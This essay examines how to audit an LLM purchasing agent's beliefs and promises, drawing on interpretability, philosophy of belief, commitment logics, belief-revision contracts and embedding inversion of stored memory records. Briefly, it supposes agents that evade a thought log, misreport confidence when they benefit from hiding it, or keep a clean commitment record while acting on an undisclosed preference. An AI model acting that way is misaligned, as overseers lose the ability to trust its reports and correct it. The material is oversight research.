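Nobody has a broad and reliable method for doing this, and Chalmers treats it as a project that will take decades. One obstacle is that a complete log would never end, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He suggests logging only active judgements or the attitudes that match a search. A harder obstacle is that there is no complete theory of what gives an internal state its content. Some theories base content on the information the state carries, and others on how the system uses the state. The first kind works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and the second often leaves several interpretations open. Content may also depend on the environment. For example, "supplier 4471" stands for Norden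 through the firm's supplier database, so the network's numbers alone don't establish the link.

Existing tools each supply part of what a thought log would need. Probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from a model's activations, require someone to choose the propositions beforehand and know which are true. Methods that discover features unaided are better at finding concepts than whole propositions, and it is unclear whether they capture goals. The reasoning a model writes before it answers is already in sentences, but it often misstates what produced the answer and is likely to omit important attitudes. Chalmers also grants that a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade a thought log.

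Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that searching inside the network can identify beliefs by itself. They start from Herrmann and Levinstein's (2024) four conditions for an internal representation to count as a belief: it should be accurate, cohere with the others, occur across different subjects and help to generate output. An internal state could meet these conditions and still be what philosophers call acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A barrister, for example, may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay stable across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with the practical stakes. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and observe what the system does.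 Friedman and Duede consider current probes far too coarse for that.

### Belief as what best predicts behaviour

If behaviour has to decide the matter anyway, one could define belief by behaviour from the start, as interpretationism does. On this account, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. The mechanism that produces the actions doesn't matter, and a stored sentence matters only so far as it improves the predictions.

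The definition looks too broad, since one could predict a thermometer's readings by attributing beliefs about the temperature to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Daniel Dennett's answer that such an attribution counts only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. They also distinguish pure interpretationism, which holds that this kind of interpretability is sufficient for belief, from a supplemented form that requires further background conditions. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if one can interpret its behaviour in this way, whether or not it has a mind. Quasi-beliefs are enough for an inspector who wants to know what the agent will order.

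A more troublesome problem for an audit is that an agent's behaviour may fit more than one set of beliefs. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies this problem, which goes back to Quine and Davidson, to Chalmers's proposal. An agent that never orders from Norden may believe that the certificate has lapsed and want to obey the safety rules, or it may believe that the certificate is valid and want to please the compliance manager. If both interpretations fit all the evidence, a thought log will partly reflect the choices of whoever designed it. The paper concludes that researchers must either give up interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave a single interpretation.

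### A test with one hidden number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist idea into a measurement. They asked whether one number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, predicts its other answers and decisions about the same case. The number z lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief in some yes-or-no proposition. For a decision j between two actions, they assume

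logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds. The constants αⱼ and βⱼ belong to the question and are the same for every case, while z belongs to the case and is the same for every question. Because βⱼ is positive, a stronger belief always makes action 1 more likely. The model is equally likely to choose either action when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, and the corresponding value of z is its decision threshold. A larger βⱼ makes the switch at the threshold sharper.

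For example, if the proposition is "Norden's certificate has lapsed", action 1 is to hold the order, and α and β have the invented values 2.77 and 2, then the threshold is 0.2. The agent would hold the order 94% of the time at z = 0.5 and 16% of the time at z = 0.1.

When a prompt asks directly for a probability, the formula treats the answers as scattered around z, which ties z to the ordinary probability scale. The formula is deliberately simple, because a flexible enough one could encode any behaviour in a single number. Smolin and Wilder also tried adding a second hidden number and allowing curved relationships, but neither detectably improved the predictions.

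They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

| Domain | What the model sees | The unknown | A decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The profile of a patient from a US health survey | Does the patient have chronic kidney disease? | Whether to recommend screening |
| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | The game as one non-werewolf player has seen it | Is a certain other player a werewolf? | Whether to vote that player out |
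| Social science | The materials of a survey experiment with two conditions | Is the average outcome higher in condition A? | Which condition to follow up |

Each model gave 16 outputs per case. Three were reports of likelihood: a number, a choice on a five-point scale and a choice among five ranges. One was the plain decision. For the other twelve, the prompt stated the terms of the decision, expressing each of four thresholds between 5% and 33.3% in three ways. For the 20% threshold, the medical prompts told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, offered a bet that would win four points or lose one, or said that a missed case was four times as bad as a needless test. The three versions should lead anyone who maximises expected value to the same choice. Stating the payoffs also reduces the problem of rival interpretations, because it leaves less room to explain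 a decision by some unknown desire.

After fitting the constants on some of the cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z for new cases from the three likelihood reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports. They scored the predictions by concordance, roughly the share of pairs of cases ranked in the right order; guessing gives 0.5. For highly capable models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90% of the variance in the models' outputs. Concordance was much lower for less capable models. For the best of the nine models, the predictions remained highly accurate even on a domain and a way of stating the decision that had both been absent from the fitting.

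The result supports the claim that belief is a useful way to describe capable models, at least in one-off decisions about a yes-or-no question. It does not show that stored records misdescribe the models, because they worked from a prompt alone and had no belief store to compare with z.

For the best models, an inspector can nearly replace the 16 questions by asking the agent how likely it thinks something is. The stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance, measured as concordance above chance, that Smolin and Wilder obtained from all the other answers together. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer guide. Weak models also needed different strengths of belief to act depending on the wording, often stronger when the prompt described the action as a bet. So a weak model that puts an event at 60% and then declines a favourable bet on it may still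 have a consistent underlying belief, which it converts into numbers and choices on different scales. In the strongest models these effects largely disappeared.

### The model and the running instance

Thousands of firms may run their agents on the same model, and each conversation or task is a separate instance of it, with its own text in the context window. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a belief belongs to the model or to the instance. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had a model write five pieces of reasoning about the unknown without settling on a number. They then drew five independent answers to the probability question from the end of each piece. If beliefs belonged to the model alone, the answers would not depend on which piece of reasoning they followed.

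In the two models tested, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, the shared reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities that a model gave for the same case. Answers from one line of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, so instances of a model have much in common. Predictions were generally better, sometimes substantially, when the answers and the decision followed the same line.

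Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to the entity we talk to, which he takes to be a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversation-based memory rather than the abstract model or a piece of hardware. Jonathan Birch disputes that anyone persists through such a thread. In a passage quoted in *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, he imagines a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment, each with full notes from the previous appointment, and denies that the notes make them the same doctor. The essay replies that successive instances share the same weights and see only the text, so the right comparison is with doctors whose brains and past experience are identical.

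The purchasing agent resembles Birch's surgery case more closely than a chatbot does, because it starts each task with a fresh context and a few retrieved notes rather than a full transcript. If a belief belongs to an instance, then only what the store preserved of the agent's beliefs in March survived into April.

### When an outside record counts as a belief

This is awkward for the version of the view that places beliefs inside the model. People hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them, and Chalmers suggests that in a neural network the weights encode these standing beliefs and the activations encode the active ones. Norden's certificate lapsed after the model was trained, so the weights contain nothing about the lapse, and between tasks there are no activations. Either the agent has no belief about the certificate until it next reads the record, or the belief is in the record.

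Chalmers co-wrote the best-known argument for the second answer. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga makes the same trip from memory. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. They also describe Twin Otto, who is internally identical to Otto but walks to 51st Street because his notebook gives the wrong address. Two purchasing agents that run on the same model differ in the same way if only one has the Norden ban in its store.

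Clark and Chalmers count the information in Otto's notebook among his beliefs because of how he uses it, and they do not extend this to every notebook. Otto rarely acts without consulting his when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and automatically endorses what he reads. They mention a fourth feature, that he consciously endorsed the information in the past, but are unsure that belief requires it. The more often someone acts without checking a record, the less clearly its contents are among their beliefs.

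Some stored notes meet these conditions. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) describes an assistant that looks up a friend's payment details, sends the friend money and stores the account it used. When asked to pay the friend again after the details have changed, it relies on the note instead of looking them up, and pays a stranger. The best explanation is that the assistant took the stored account to be the friend's, and an inspector would find this out by reading the note.

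Other agents hardly use what they store. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) gave agents a store they could query in about 100 microseconds, fast enough to consult at every step of their reasoning. The agents wrote up to 17 items to it but read it only once per run, through a search that returned at most eight. In the version without a filter against duplicate entries, every fact the agents failed to recall was in the store but missing from the results of that search. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that the condition of automatic endorsement failed because of how the agent's loop used the store. In another experiment, ordinary code checked the store before every action to see whether the agent had already taken it. When the store was fast, the agents took none of 12 possible redundant actions. When each lookup took 110 milliseconds longer, too long for the time allowed for memory,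 they took an average of 7.2.

Philosophers have long objected that being closely coupled to a notebook does not make it part of a person's mind. Khan and Lipizzi concede that their measurements cannot refute this and claim only that the store plays the same functional role. That role is what matters for an audit, so whether the Norden record counts as the agent's belief depends on how the firm built the agent. A hook that reads the ban before every order would do more to make the record a belief than any improvement in its wording.

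### Auditing one past decision

An inspector who arrives in June wants to know what the agent believed when it placed the order on 28 April. On the interpretationist account, they would have to put a range of questions to the agent as it was then. This requires the same version of the model, which its provider may have withdrawn, and the full context, including the records retrieved and any reasoning the agent had produced. If the firm saved everything but the reasoning, questioning new instances will show what the model tends to conclude from that material, which may differ from what the April instance concluded. A compliance manager without access to the model could not carry out this audit, although they could read the record in a minute.

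Supporters of the view can reply that the inferred belief need not replace the record, because the two are most useful when compared. Suppose the store records 0.9 confidence that the certificate has lapsed. The inspector restores the saved context to just before the order and asks several copies of the agent for the probability that the certificate has lapsed. If the answers cluster around 0.3, the record did not guide the decision, and the inspector next checks whether the agent failed to retrieve it or gave more weight to something else. If they cluster around 0.9, the agent believed the record and ordered anyway, so the fault is in how it weighed the risk.

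With a capable model, the firm could run this check by asking one extra question when the agent places each order, and store the answer with the order. It should ask a copy of the running instance, since a question in the agent's own context could change what the agent does next. However, the figure of over 90% comes from experiments in which the models had no evident reason to misreport. If an agent benefited from hiding its estimate, its answers might be less informative.

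A mismatch between the two numbers is also not always a fault. The manager asked the agent to hold orders until Norden renewed its certificate, not for its opinion on whether the certificate was still valid. An agent that puts the chance of a lapse at 0.3 and holds the order anyway has done what it agreed to do, even though its belief differs from the record. It is treating the lapse as settled for the purpose of acting, which is acceptance in Friedman and Duede's sense.

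## The view that only public commitments can be checked

The compliance manager can check the agent's promise of 3 March against the order log without knowing what the agent has believed since then.

Some researchers conclude that an inspector should audit an agent's public commitments and not its beliefs. Their argument dates from the 1990s, when computer scientists were designing software agents that would trade with agents from other companies.

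### Why a definition based on belief cannot be tested

Agents from different makers need a common language, and designers gave it message types such as "inform", "request" and "promise". An obvious way to define these types is by the sender's state of mind. By this definition, an agent informs another that the valves are in stock only if it believes they are and wants the other to believe it too. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, was working on a language of this kind.

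The computer scientist Munindar Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objected that nobody could tell whether an agent complied with a standard requiring it to believe what it says. An outsider cannot verify an agent's beliefs without access to its internal construction, and even with that access, the theories of belief then available did not give a unique answer about what it believed. If a sales agent says that valves are in stock when they are not, the buyer cannot tell an honest mistake from a breach of the standard, so the standard is useless as a requirement on other people's agents.

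Singh also argued that communication is public by nature. In an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid whether or not the bidder meant to make one, and pressing "submit" in an online shop authorises a charge to the customer's card. He therefore defined each message type by the commitments it creates. An observer, who may be one of the agents, records these commitments as messages create and change them, and compares the record with what the agents do. The observer needs the messages and the published meanings of their types, but not the agents' code.

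This approach still has a place for sincerity. Singh borrowed from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas the idea that every message makes three claims, and he treated each claim as a commitment:

| Claim | "Norden's certificate has lapsed" (inform) | "I will hold orders from Norden" (promise) | How someone else can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The certificate has lapsed | The agent will hold the orders | Look at the registry or the order log |
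| Sincerity | The agent believes this | The agent intends this | Infer the agent's state of mind from its other messages and actions |
| Justification | The agent has reason to know this | The agent is able to do this | Ask an authority that both sides recognise |

An insincere agent therefore breaks a commitment, and contradictory statements made at about the same time may expose its insincerity. But Singh concedes that nobody can test sincerity reliably without strong assumptions about how the agent works, so he rules out relying on sincerity where agents have different owners.

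The strength of the argument today depends on who is inspecting. Smolin and Wilder's experiments suggest that someone who can question copies of a capable model can learn a good deal about what it believes. The purchasing firm could do this with its own agent but not with Norden's sales agent, so Singh's objection still largely holds between firms.

### Hamblin's commitment store

Philosophers had already devised a record of this kind for debates. Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970) has a chapter on "formal dialectic", the study of conversations in which people take turns under fixed rules. Some rules determine what a speaker may say next, and others govern commitment stores, which record the commitments each speaker makes at each turn, according to teaching notes at McMaster University.

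A commitment store is a public list of what a speaker has asserted or conceded, and it need not match what the speaker believes. Mackenzie, a former member of Hamblin's seminar, writes in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (2011) that belief and other inner states played no part in Hamblin's theory. Hamblin preferred the word "accepted" to "believed". *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) explains that one of Hamblin's tests for a good argument was whether the other party accepted its premises, which they might do even if the premises were false.

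Under one of Mackenzie's dialogue rules, a speaker who is asked "Is it the case that p?" must reply with p, its denial or "I'm not sure". Suppose a colleague asks the purchasing agent on 28 April whether Norden has renewed its certificate. If the agent says it has, that statement enters the agent's commitment store, even if the agent privately puts the chance of renewal at 30%. An inspector can compare it with the statement of 3 March that the certificate had lapsed and ask what happened in between. If the agent says it isn't sure, it commits itself to neither answer.

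Such a record is useful even when the participants don't believe each other. Venant and Asher (2015), in *Dynamics of Public Commitments in Dialogue*, give the example of political debates, where neither side expects to change the other's mind. They also imagine someone asking a housemate "Did you eat all of my cookies?" while knowing the answer and expecting a lie. The asker wants a reply on record to confront the housemate with later. A manager who distrusts the purchasing agent could likewise ask it before each order whether the ban still applies.

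Venant and Asher also note that people can disagree about what someone has committed to, which is a difficulty for this approach. In one of their dialogues, a man says that he has a piano lesson, that the shop will be closed when he gets back and that there is no more beer. His listener takes this as a request to go to the shop and refuses. The man denies having asked. A speaker may also be ambiguous on purpose, to avoid a commitment that an opponent could attack.

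This matters more for LLM agents than for the agents Singh had in mind, which labelled every message with its type. An LLM agent writes ordinary sentences, so the inspector has to decide whether "Norden orders will wait for now" is a promise or a forecast, and how long "for now" lasts. Both sides can at least see the sentence being interpreted. The firm could remove much of the doubt by making the agent record its promises in a fixed form.

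### A refund promise from creation to fulfilment or violation

Singh provides such a form. A commitment, as defined by Singh, in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, has four parts:

C(x, y, r, u)

The debtor x is committed to the creditor y that, if the condition r holds, x will bring about the result u. If r is always true, the commitment is unconditional.

Suppose the purchasing agent buys valves from another supplier, Halden. On 29 April Halden's sales agent writes that if the valves have not arrived by the end of 12 May, Halden will refund the price by the end of 26 May. Halden is the debtor, the purchasing firm is the creditor, late delivery is the condition and the refund is the promised result. An inspector can follow the commitment through the log:

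| What the log shows | What happens to the commitment |
|---|---|
| 29 April: Halden's agent sends the promise | It comes into existence as C(Halden, firm, late, refund) |
| End of 12 May: no delivery | The condition holds, so it becomes C(Halden, firm, true, refund) |
| 20 May: the refund arrives | Halden has fulfilled it, and it is no longer active |
| Or, end of 26 May: no refund | Halden has violated it |

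If the valves arrive on 10 May, the condition can no longer come true, and Halden has neither kept nor broken its promise. The inspector never needs to know what Halden's agent believed or intended. Even if the agent planned to keep the money, a refund on 20 May still fulfils the commitment.

Two of Singh's rules explain the middle of this example. Detachment removes a condition once it has been met, and it can remove several conditions one at a time. If Halden owes the refund only when the valves are late and the buyer asks for it in writing, then after 12 May the only remaining condition is the written request. Discharge ends a commitment as soon as the promised result holds. A list of active commitments therefore looks the same whether Halden has paid or never promised anything, so an inspector also needs the history.

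The dates in the example are an addition to Singh's logic, which has no timestamps or durations, although he notes that many applications need them. Without a deadline, nobody could show that Halden had broken its promise, because the money might still arrive later. Deadlines also make the inspector depend on a complete log, since the inspector can't distinguish an unrecorded delivery from one that never happened.

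A condition is easier to check if it stays true once it becomes true, such as "the payment has been made", because messages can then arrive late or out of order without changing the verdict. Singh observes that people who model business dealings often assume such conditions. It would be better for the ban to end when "Norden has renewed its certificate since 3 March" than when "Norden's certificate is valid", because the certificate can lapse again.

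The refund also shows why a commitment differs from an intention. Singh objects that under an earlier logic, which treated commitments as intentions, a vendor could intend to avoid failure only if it could guarantee success. But if success were guaranteed, nobody would need the promise of a refund. A vendor that promises to pay if something goes wrong should still be free to try to prevent the failure.

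### Claims and promises

Some messages can be read either as a practical commitment, like the refund, or as a dialectical one, a claim that the speaker stands by. In Singh's example, a broker who quotes a stock price may be stating the current price or offering to sell at that price. If the market price turns out to be different, the broker has made a false statement in the first case but still owes the buyer a sale at the quoted price in the second.

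Claims and promises differ in timing. Someone who claims that bond yields are up and that interest rates are low is claiming that both are true now. But a merchant who promises to ship goods and to send a warranty has not promised to do both at the same moment. In Singh's logic, "and" means "at the same time", so the merchant's promises can be combined only under extra assumptions, for example that the promised results stay true once achieved, as "the goods have been shipped" does.

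The purchasing agent made a practical commitment in its promise to the manager on 3 March, and a dialectical one when it told a colleague on 28 April that Norden looked fine. Singh's consistency rule forbids a debtor to commit to a result and its opposite towards the same creditor under the same condition. The rule does not apply here, because the agent's two commitments differ in kind and were made to different people. Ordering 200 valves breaks the promise to the manager, but telling the colleague that Norden looks fine does not.

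The agent could also try to withdraw its promise before placing an order. In Singh's account, agents can cancel commitments, subject to further commitments about when they may do so. The firm might require the agent to notify the manager and wait for a reply. If the agent placed an order before the reply, anyone could see the violation in the log.

### An official belief held by a coordinating program

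Alqithami's *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* extends this approach from promises to beliefs. Its router maintains an official belief that resembles an entry in a commitment store, and nobody has to establish whether any model shares that belief.

A contract consists of triggers, an update rule for each trigger, an order of priority and a fallback. In each round the router takes these steps:

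1. It collects the pieces of evidence in the incoming messages and discards any that fail validation.
2. It checks which triggers the messages satisfy. If there are none, it applies the fallback.
3. Otherwise it takes the trigger with the highest priority and checks that at least one piece of valid evidence supports it. If this check fails, it applies the fallback.
4. If the check succeeds, it computes the new belief and files a certificate that names the trigger and the evidence.

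Alqithami works through an example about a disputed news story, and the same numbers fit Norden. Say that the official probability that the certificate has lapsed is 0.6. Norden's salesman writes that everyone knows the certificate is fine, but he attaches nothing. The fallback mixes the current belief with an even split in the proportion nine to one, which gives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59. "Lapsed" remains the leading answer. Then a signed registry entry arrives that shows a valid certificate. The rule for contrary evidence divides the odds by four:

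p′ = p / (p + 4(1 − p)) = 0.59 / (0.59 + 1.64) ≈ 0.265

"Valid" now leads, and the certificate on file names the registry entry.

The salesman can lower the probability by sending emails without evidence, though never below 0.5. Seven such emails would bring it to about 0.548. If the firm had set its ordering software to block Norden only while the probability was at least 0.55, those emails would reopen the account. The firm can prevent this by choosing a fallback that leaves the belief unchanged, which the contract also permits.

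Alqithami proves several guarantees, all for a fixed and finite list of possible answers. They rest on different assumptions:

| Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Messages without valid evidence cannot change the leading answer | Every trigger requires valid evidence, the fallback preserves the leading answer, and the router follows the contract exactly |
| Such messages cannot raise confidence either | The fallback also never raises the highest probability |
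| Every change of leading answer has a certificate naming a rule and some evidence | The assumptions in the first row, and the router rejects certificates without evidence |
| Wording and sender make no difference | The rules and the router's checks depend only on the valid evidence, in a fixed context |
| A correct leading answer stays correct | The evidence is also true, recent and about this case, and the rules never turn good evidence into a wrong answer |

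The router must either compute each new belief itself or verify the computation. If it only approved certificates, an agent could cite a genuine registry entry and still report any probability.

The last guarantee helps an inspector diagnose errors. If a correct official answer becomes wrong, at that step the router miscalculated, accepted a faulty certificate, used evidence that was out of date or about another case, relied on false evidence, or applied a bad rule. A detailed enough log can reveal the first three faults. The inspector has to look outside the log to find out whether the registry entry was true.

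In Alqithami's experiments, the rules blocked corrections as well as errors, and some wrong answers were still accepted. One experiment used 3,000 questions that GPT-4o had answered alone and then again after social pressure and a chance to reflect. The contract blocked all 697 changes of answer because no valid evidence had entered the discussion. Of these changes, 327 would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, but 249 would have corrected a mistake. On the 200 scientific claims, where evidence was available, the router accepted 51 updates with certificates, and 20 of the accepted answers were wrong.

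Stricter contracts can lower accuracy. In a simulation with five pieces of evidence, each with a 20% chance of carrying the wrong label, final accuracy was 91.5% when the contract required three pieces to agree and 51.1% when it required all five. Most agents had started with the wrong answer, and the stricter contract often kept them from correcting it. The looser contract did no better than the same arithmetic without a contract, so its advantage was the certificates.

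### Hidden aims and unspoken beliefs

Critics can object that checking only public commitments leaves out what people most want to know about an agent. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps every promise but steers orders towards Halden because it wrongly believes that other suppliers' valves crack in the cold. It has never stated this belief or promised anything about how it chooses between approved suppliers, so its record is clean. An agent with something to hide could also keep its record clean by promising little and speaking vaguely. And auditors can't establish that a promise was broken until after the event, which is tolerable when a refund is late but not when a faulty valve has injured someone.

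Defenders of this view can reply that holding someone to account doesn't require access to their mind. A buyer can demand a promised refund without proving what the seller intended. The firm could also add to the agent's commitments by requiring it to choose the cheapest approved supplier, or to give a reason for every exception. A hidden preference for Halden would then show up as a broken commitment as soon as it affected an order.

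This reply is convincing about responsibility for past conduct. It is a weaker guide to what the agent will do in situations that no promise covers, and nobody can write a promise for every situation. Asking the agent for reasons also brings back the claim of sincerity, which Singh could not reliably test. A firm can ignore what Halden's agent believes if it only wants its money back from Halden, but before letting its own agent place orders ten times as large, it has good reason to look beyond that agent's public commitments.

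On the public view, the agent's commitment to the manager comes from the message of 3 March, so it survives even if the software deletes the sentence from the belief store. A resolution that the agent has stored but told nobody about does not commit it to anyone. The authoritative record is therefore the message log, which record-keeping law may already require the firm to keep, and the store is only the agent's working copy. An inspector should still compare the two, because an agent that retains nothing else between tasks is likely to break any promise missing from its store.

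## Can a person read a belief from its vector?

Suppose the inspector arrives in June and finds that someone has deleted the text of the purchasing agent's records but left the vector database. The record of 3 March is now a list of 1,536 numbers with an identifier and a date. The inspector must turn that list back into a sentence before comparing the store with the message log.

Encoder models only convert text to vectors, but research on embedding inversion has shown that short texts can often be reconstructed from their embeddings. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes a common assumption to the contrary, that an embedding keeps a text's meaning but discards its wording, which would make reconstruction impossible. A reconstruction's usefulness to an inspector depends on which words they need, because it can get the subject right and still get the commitment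 wrong.

### Reconstructing a sentence from its embedding

The best-known method is vec2text, which John Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023. Whoever runs it needs the vector, the name of the encoder that produced it, and the ability to call that encoder on texts of their own. It works by repeated correction:

1. A model called the inverter takes the stored vector and writes a first guess at the text.
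2. The software embeds the guess with the same encoder.
3. A model called the corrector receives the stored vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two and the words of the guess. It writes a new guess.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 until the cosine similarity between the two vectors stops rising or it reaches a set number of rounds.

If e is the stored vector, x the current guess and ê the vector of that guess, the corrector computes

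x_new = C(e, ê, e − ê, x)

The difference e − ê gives the direction of the guess's error. The corrector has learned from millions of examples how changes in wording move a vector. That training is specific to one encoder. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 61 hours on five graphics processors to train a corrector for a current OpenAI encoder.

An invented run on the Norden record might look like this:

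| Round | Guess | Similarity to the stored vector |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | Norway orders need a safety certificate | 0.81 |
| 1 | Do not order from Norway without a safety certificate | 0.91 |
| 2 | Do not order from Norden until its safety certificate is reviewed | 0.98 |
| 3 | Do not order from Norden until the safety certificate is reviewed | 0.98 |

The software's final output is a fluent sentence very similar to the original. But in the reconstruction the ban ends when somebody reviews it, rather than when Norden renews its certificate.

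In 2023 Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of test passages exactly from their vectors. The passages were 32 tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that models process) and came from the same collection as the training passages. The model's first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction raised the share of exact matches to 41%, and it reached 92% only when the software also carried several candidate sentences from round to round. Seputis and Langerak (2025) reran the published model in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and recovered 94%.

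Recovery depends heavily on the length of the passage and on whether the tool was trained for that length. With an older OpenAI encoder, both studies recovered 8% of passages of about 81 tokens. With the same encoder, the 2023 study recovered 61% of 32-token passages using a version of vec2text trained for that length. That version is not public, and Seputis and Langerak recovered under 5% when they used the version for longer texts instead. So even if an inspector fails to reconstruct a record, the information may still be in the vector.

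### Recovery from current encoders

Elaasar and Lopes adapted vec2text to two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and compared them with GTR-base, the encoder behind the 92% result. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The Norden record has 64. The table gives the share of texts that they recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces:

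| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These rates are well below 92%, but that doesn't mean newer encoders are harder to invert. GTR-base itself fell to 11% on general instructions. The test texts differed in kind from the training passages, and the software ran at most five rounds with a single candidate sentence. A search with more rounds or more candidates might recover more.

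Health-related instructions were the easiest to recover, perhaps because many of them follow stock patterns, such as questions about the symptoms of a disease. A model that recognizes the pattern can fill in much of the sentence from its knowledge of English. Elaasar and Lopes did not run a control in which the software receives a vector from some other text and they count how many words it still gets right, so their results do not separate what the vector contributed from what the model would have guessed anyway.

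An agent's records probably follow stock patterns too. After seeing a few examples of "Do not order from (supplier) until (condition)", an inspector could guess most of the words without any vector. The inspector needs to recover the supplier and the condition, but Elaasar and Lopes did not measure the recovery of names and numbers separately. They measured overall closeness with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context. With the OpenAI encoder, reconstructions of general instructions scored 95 out of 100 although only a quarter were exact, so many of the inexact ones must have been close. Confusing "renewed" with "reviewed" would probably lower a sentence's score only slightly.

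The closest evidence on recovering arbitrary names and numbers comes from passwords. Seputis and Langerak embedded 1,000 leaked passwords at each of three levels of difficulty. With the older OpenAI encoder, vec2text recovered 36% of the easy ones (such as "mafia4"), 22% of the medium ones (such as "tribon1399") and 4% of the hard ones, although it had not been trained on passwords. With GTR-base it recovered none. So an embedding can preserve a meaningless string, and an inspector might be able to recover a supplier number such as "4471" from a vector. But each password was the whole text, whereas a record would contain a dozen other words besides the supplier number, which could make the number harder to recover.

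### Inversion without special training

A firm may use an encoder for which nobody has trained vec2text. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, offer a method for this case, ZSinvert. An ordinary language model proposes the next word, and the software keeps the 30 partial sentences whose embeddings lie closest to the stored vector. The first pass starts from the prompt "tell me a story". Later passes ask for sentences similar to the best one so far. A correction model then rewrites the candidates more naturally. The researchers trained it once, in ten minutes, on failed reconstructions from a single encoder, and it also improved results for three others. Nine rounds take about 90 seconds on one graphics processor.

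ZSinvert is less precise than vec2text. On web passages, its reconstructions scored between 50 and 60 out of 100 for words shared with the original. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on emails from the energy company Enron, and GPT-4 judged that more than 80% of the reconstructions leaked at least some information about the original. In one email, somebody is printing a picture of St. Lucie County and is excited that it will make money. The reconstruction mentions St. Lucie, printing, the picture and the money, but it adds congratulations and changes "that picture" to "my picture".

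This leak is serious if the vectors are stolen, since a thief can profit from any names and subjects recovered from them. An inspector probably already knows that the agent dealt with Norden about a certificate, and needs to find out whether the ban was conditional, on what, and until when. A reconstruction that confirmed only the subject would help the inspector find which of 5,000 vectors concern Norden, but it would be weak evidence of what the agent had committed to.

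The inspector also can't rely on the similarity score to pick the better of two imperfect reconstructions. For GTR-base, the correction model raised the overlap with the original words from 32 to 54, but the average cosine similarity fell from 0.94 to 0.87. The garbled, uncorrected versions were closer to the stored vector because the search had chosen every word for closeness. A high score also doesn't guarantee an exact reconstruction. In tests on 81-token passages, the average similarity was 0.99, but only 8% of the reconstructions were exact.

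### Re-embedding a known text

An inspector who has both the text and the vector does not need to reconstruct the text and can use only the second step of vec2text. They embed the stored text again with the same version of the encoder and compare the result with the stored vector. If the stored vector was made from that text, the cosine similarity is 1, apart from rounding errors.

This check catches records whose text was changed without updating the vector, which some databases allow. Suppose someone changed the Norden record in May to "Norden is approved for all orders" but left the old vector in place. The check might return 0.93. That number is hard to interpret alone, so the inspector should run the check on the whole store. If every other record scores about 1, somebody edited this record's text after the software had computed the vector, or attached the wrong vector. If all the records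 score low, the more likely cause is a different encoder version or setting. Some software, for example, adds a title or a label to each text before embedding it.

A pass shows only that the text and the vector match. If someone edits a record and computes a new vector from the edited text, the record will still pass, so the check cannot replace a history of changes. The check can also miss an edit near the end of a long record, because some encoders ignore text beyond a maximum length.

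The same operation helps when the text is missing but the inspector has a good idea of what it said, because testing a guess is much easier than reconstructing a sentence. If the record took the form "Do not order from (supplier) until (date)", then 40 suppliers and 365 dates would give 14,600 possible sentences, and a program could embed them all and look for one with a similarity of 1. However, the agent wrote the record in its own words, which the inspector doesn't know, so the assumed form may be wrong. The inspector could use vec2text to recover the general shape of the sentence and then try different suppliers, dates and conditions where the wording is uncertain. In the invented run above, they would replace "reviewed" with "renewed", "received", "replaced" and so on until the similarity reached 1.

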